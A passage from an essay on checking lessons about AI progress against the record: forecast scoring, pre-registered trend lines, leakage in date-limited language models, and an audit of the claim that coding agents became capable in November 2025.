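where p is the chance of the harm, e is the share of it that the precaution would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the precaution. Take the 9% from the warnings example and suppose that the precaution would prevent half of the harm. It is then worthwhile if the harm is more than about 22 times the cost. With the mistaken figure of 90%, the harm would need to be only about 2.2 times the cost. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, both figures favour acting, and the error makes no difference to the decision. If it is ten times the cost, the error reverses the decision.

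A very large H can therefore make up for a lot of uncertainty about p, but only if the precaution works. If e is zero, the left side is zero however large H is. An accurate history matters most here, because people usually choose a precaution to fit what they think went wrong last time. The warehouse owner who banned smoking was right that a fire would be disastrous, but the ban left the faulty cable in place.

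Precautions can also do harm, which should be counted in C. In another passage from his essay, quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark warned that governments rarely give back powers. He preferred a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one risk. GPT-2's delay does fairly well by this standard, because it lasted nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time. A small chance of preventing serious misuse might have justified the delay, but a permanent ban on publishing language models would have required much better evidence than anyone had in 2019.

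## Ways to check a lesson against the record

People drawing a safety lesson from an AI advance can take some steps before the advance and others afterwards. Controlled experiments have found that brief training and teamwork make forecasts more accurate. Researchers have also tested language models trained only on old text, with mixed results. The other practices, such as fixing a trend line in advance or studying comparison cases, are reasonable, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they lead to better lessons about AI.

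### Write forecasts that somebody can score

A forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Suppose that in December 2024 somebody gave a 70% chance that the best published score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of 2025. The best score was 80.9%, so the outcome counts as 0 and the Brier penalty is

(0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who had said 30% would get 0.09. The rule should also specify whose scores count and how many attempts a model gets, because companies report results under different conditions.

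The best evidence for this practice comes from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015, in which volunteers forecast hundreds of political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% relative to a control group. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams of 10 to 15 people did better than people working alone in all four years. These experiments measured the accuracy of forecasts made before the events, so they don't show that the forecasters drew better lessons afterwards.

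Forecasters also need to see their written forecasts again later. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a questionnaire of about 30 questions on the future of AI and offered to email reminders every January from 2026 to 2030. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he wrote that many people he spoke to were very confident about AI, and that five years earlier they would have been equally confident and completely wrong. This was his impression when the questionnaire opened, before there were any answers to score.

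The questionnaire can test that impression. For about half the questions, the person gives a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Someone who judges their own uncertainty well should miss about 1.5 of 15 such questions on average, and would miss five or more only about 1% of the time. Five misses would therefore suggest overconfidence, unless a single surprise, such as a general speed-up in AI, had pushed several answers out of range together.

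Experts can do well on this kind of test. Alexander reports that by mid-2023, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had missed with their 90% ranges only once. They had expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. But very wide ranges seldom miss, so a fair score should also reward narrow ones.

Scoring forecasts can correct people's ideas about which way they tend to err. The blog Planned Obsolescence scored forecasts that its author had registered a year earlier, in December 2024. They were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI revenue, which the author called the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

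The most common failure is that the rule for judging a forecast doesn't fit what happens. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's prediction of when AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. After the prediction, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that the agents could write up the work unaided. *Hurtling through 2026* counts the prediction as beaten "in spirit", because its author had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. That may be right, but it relies on a memory of what the forecast meant, and a written forecast should make that unnecessary.

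Forecasters can also score well by gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many questions may depend on one uncertain event. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether AI progress speeds up, and the chance of that is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 100% each time scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but ranks first half the time. One excellent year is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI.

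### Fix the trend line before the release

AlphaGo's win was between a year late and 12 years early, depending on the baseline. An analyst can avoid choosing a baseline after the fact by publishing a plan before a model comes out. The plan should name the measure, its scale, the models to compare, the start of the trend and how far ahead of the trend a result must be to count as a jump.

Three scales, two starting dates and two comparison groups would allow 12 different analyses. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a jump, and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

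1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The real figure would be lower because analyses of the same data tend to give similar results, but it would still be well above 5% for anyone who reported only the most striking result.

Epoch AI checked its curves against later data, and Anthropic recalculated its trend at earlier release dates. These checks have some of the same benefits as a plan made in advance, but the people who designed them could already see the whole record. Even a plan made in advance only limits what an analyst can do with the data, and doesn't protect anyone's memory from hindsight.

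Writing a plan takes perhaps an afternoon. The main risk is that the chosen test becomes too easy before the model arrives, as happened to AISI with Claude Mythos Preview. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so a plan should name a harder test as a backup.

### Save the tasks that models fail

Willison advises people to record tasks that current models fail, to retry on later ones. He got the tip from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He would also like companies to publish, with each new model, an example prompt that their previous model failed and the new one can handle.

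To compare an old model fairly with a new one, the notes should include the exact prompt, the files, the software and the rule for success. The old model should also be run again. Suppose somebody saves 20 tasks after a model has failed each of them once, though it has a 50% chance of success on each. If the same model tried them again, it would succeed at about ten. A new model that was no better would do equally well and might look like a breakthrough.

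The practice is inexpensive, but it takes steady effort, and Willison had stopped maintaining his own list before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. It also becomes impossible once a company withdraws the old model.

### Build the timeline from earlier records

A timeline of what people knew before an event should contain only documents dated before it, and those dates need checking. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

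Even correctly dated results can reflect later events, because a present-day search engine ranks them. When one team searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. The team strongly suspects that later knowledge affected the ranking but could not prove it. A search for early signs of ChatGPT probably has the same problem.

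One way to check a lesson is to read documents chosen by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every paper from one conference or every post on a forum in one week. This may take days of reading, and it can't recover private records.

Numbers should be checked as carefully as documents, because they can be revised later. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for earlier years. Many databases now contain only the revised figures. METR has likewise published several estimates for the same AI models, so a timeline should use the estimate that was available on each date it covers.

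### Ask readers who don't know the outcome

A reviewer can give this timeline to people who don't know what happened next and ask them how likely several outcomes were. If they give the real outcome a 15% chance, it is hard to argue that everyone should have seen it coming. A second group, who know the outcome, can answer the same question from the same timeline. The difference between the two groups' estimates shows how much knowing the outcome changes the answer.

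This review method is based on Fischhoff's experiment. Attempts to replicate his results have produced conflicting findings, so the benefit may be small in some cases. Nobody seems to have tried the method on lessons about AI.

The greatest difficulty with this check is finding readers who don't already know the outcome, since almost everyone who could understand the documents has heard of ChatGPT. The check might work better with less famous releases. Readers could see the launch notes of five models, with the names and dates removed, and pick the one they think programmers later praised most. They would be right one time in five by guessing.

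Whoever prepares the documents knows the answer and may leave hints in them. Language models are not yet much help in finding these hints. Fettach and De Bie asked six leading models to mark passages that might bias a reader, through hindsight or in eight other ways. The best model scored 0.22 for overlap with the agreed answers, while two trained people scored 0.50 for overlap with each other. The models tended to mark passages with superficial signs of a bias, whether or not the bias was there.

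### Test the favoured cause

By the time anyone checks a lesson, people have usually settled on one cause. A reviewer should write down one or two rival causes, work out what evidence each would leave, and spend as much time looking for that evidence as for evidence of the accepted cause. The experiments on "considering the opposite" support using a short list of alternatives, though none of them involved AI.

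The next check is whether the same cause was present when nothing remarkable happened. Suppose eight of ten models hailed as breakthroughs had heavy training on tasks with checkable answers, but so did 40 of 50 ordinary releases. The share is 80% in both groups, so the training can't by itself explain why those ten stood out.

Good comparison cases can be hard to find. Mellers and colleagues note that an analyst studying the Syrian civil war can only compare it with other civil wars, which are few and differ in many ways. The training in the forecasting tournaments taught people to consider several sets of comparable cases, but it also taught them other techniques, so the experiments can't show how much the comparisons helped.

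Finally, anyone making a causal claim should state what would have happened without the cause. Mellers and colleagues warn that policymakers tend to answer this from their favourite theories. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions before a decision. For example, a forecaster could estimate how many programmers will use coding agents daily by March if a company releases a new model in November, and how many if it doesn't.

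The difference between the two answers shows how much the forecaster expects the release to matter. Only one answer can be scored, because the company either releases the model or does not. The comparison is also imperfect if the company would release the model only when it was unusually good or when demand was already rising.

### Language models that stop at a date

Nobody can go back and survey people in 1930, or in 2021, about what they expected. A language model trained only on text from before a certain date might be a partial substitute. In *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), the developers present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how much later events surprised it:

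surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte, and at 2⁻¹⁵⁰ it is 1.5 bits per byte. Across nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, average surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events. Surprise scores from its model, trained on text up to 1913, were also higher for later events, while those from an ordinary modern model stayed fairly flat. Both results suggest that the date limits mostly work.

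A language model's probabilities are weaker evidence of what people expected. The model may assign low probability to a description full of new words even if people had long foreseen the event. It may also assign high probability to a description of an event that few people foresaw. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), which applies a similar measure to scientific papers, warns that the measure may miss discoveries whose novelty lies in methods, computing or data. Many AI advances are of that kind, since a familiar method with far more computing power can be described in familiar words.

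The model's own answers are hard to interpret. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely. That could reflect real opinion in 1930 or just be plausible writing. Levine and colleagues also found that talkie can give some details of that war and of the United Nations, because later text had slipped into its training data.

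The developers blame leaks of this kind on misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on old Polish texts, treats the date on a printed source as a claim to check before relying on it.

Later training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used present-day Claude models to help turn talkie into a chatbot, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. Luo and colleagues limited the answers used to train their model to words from the old source passage and a short list of common function words.

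*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers. They did much worse than commercial models when they had to write the answers themselves, and no model was fully persuasive. For now, measuring the probability a historical model assigns to a given answer seems safer than relying on the answers it writes.

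For recent AI advances, the closest tool is a set of twelve models from *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 hours of GPU time to train, or about $4,000 at $2 an hour. The 2024 model could not identify Claude Code and gave a made-up answer.

These models are too small to be good forecasters. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Yearly cutoffs are also imprecise for an event such as ChatGPT's launch, which came a month before the end of 2022. None of the models is recent enough to help with November 2025.

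### How the outcome leaks into the test

Ordinary language models are much more capable, so researchers sometimes ask them to forecast past events while ignoring what they learned later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 questions. Without special instructions, the models did much better on questions that were settled before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that gap. Their written reasoning seldom mentioned later events, so a reader could not have detected the problem by reading it.

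Part of the gap may arise because models legitimately have more information about the months around their cutoff, which can look just like memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did better, relative to human forecasters, on the older questions.

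Real leakage makes a test least trustworthy for events that surprised people and then received heavy coverage, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and these are the cases that matter most here. This assumes, as Zhang and Stadie's formula does, that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth. Suppose a forecast made without leakage would have given an event a 20% chance, and the event happened. The Brier penalty is 0.64. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. If the forecast without leakage would already have been 90%, the penalty would have been only 0.01, so leakage could improve the score very little.

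The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a test in 2026 includes only settled questions, and one asks whether an AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad before 2030, the answer has to be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

A model's stated cutoff date is also approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but with a suitable prompt the model gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. It may have guessed the date, since newspapers had already discussed the visit.

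Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question. Random guessing is the wrong baseline because a model can beat it without knowing the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth. Even models that could not have known the answer reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, because dates and eras are clues. The safest test is still to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the results.

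### An audit of the November 2025 claim

The claim that "coding agents became capable in November 2025" needs a definite meaning before it can be checked. "Became capable" could mean that the models' ability leapt that month, or that programmers began to trust agents with longer jobs. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* faced a similar choice when grading an essay on AI, and graded the reading that the essay's policy advice depended on. By that rule, someone who cites November as proof that abilities can leap without warning has to defend the claim that the models' ability leapt that month.

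| Check | What the record contains | Effect on the claim of a leap |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecasts | Median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%; the result was 80.9% | Against |
| Trend | Estimates for Opus 4.5 run from two months late to just over three months early, with no plan fixed beforehand | Mostly against |
| Saved failures | Willison's list had run out | None |
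| Records from the time | Willison found no clear difference on release day; other early users were enthusiastic | Mixed |
| Readers who don't know the outcome | No such review | None |
| Rival causes | Cheaper use, free time over the holidays and practice with agents | Weakens it |
| Comparison case | Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored a point higher on Epoch AI's general index | Weakens it slightly |
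| Without the new model | Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept the same pace | Against, but only one person's experience |

Two other records are harder to interpret. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, had expected superhuman coding later than the *AI 2027* team did. It reports that three members of that team moved towards its view during 2025, and that two moved back in early 2026. Something evidently impressed those two, but they could have been reacting to the same programmers' stories that the audit is meant to check.

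The other concerns how much AI speeds up programmers. In a reply about its grading, the AI Futures Project wrote that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. It had since lowered the earlier estimate because of METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. There was almost no progress in 2025 relative to the original estimate but a good deal relative to the revised one, and neither comparison can show that a change happened in November.

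The record supports the claim that, between November 2025 and February 2026, a number of experienced programmers came to trust coding agents with longer jobs after the models improved roughly on trend. This gives little support to a lesson about sudden leaps in ability, and fits better with the idea that steady improvement can change how people work within a few months.
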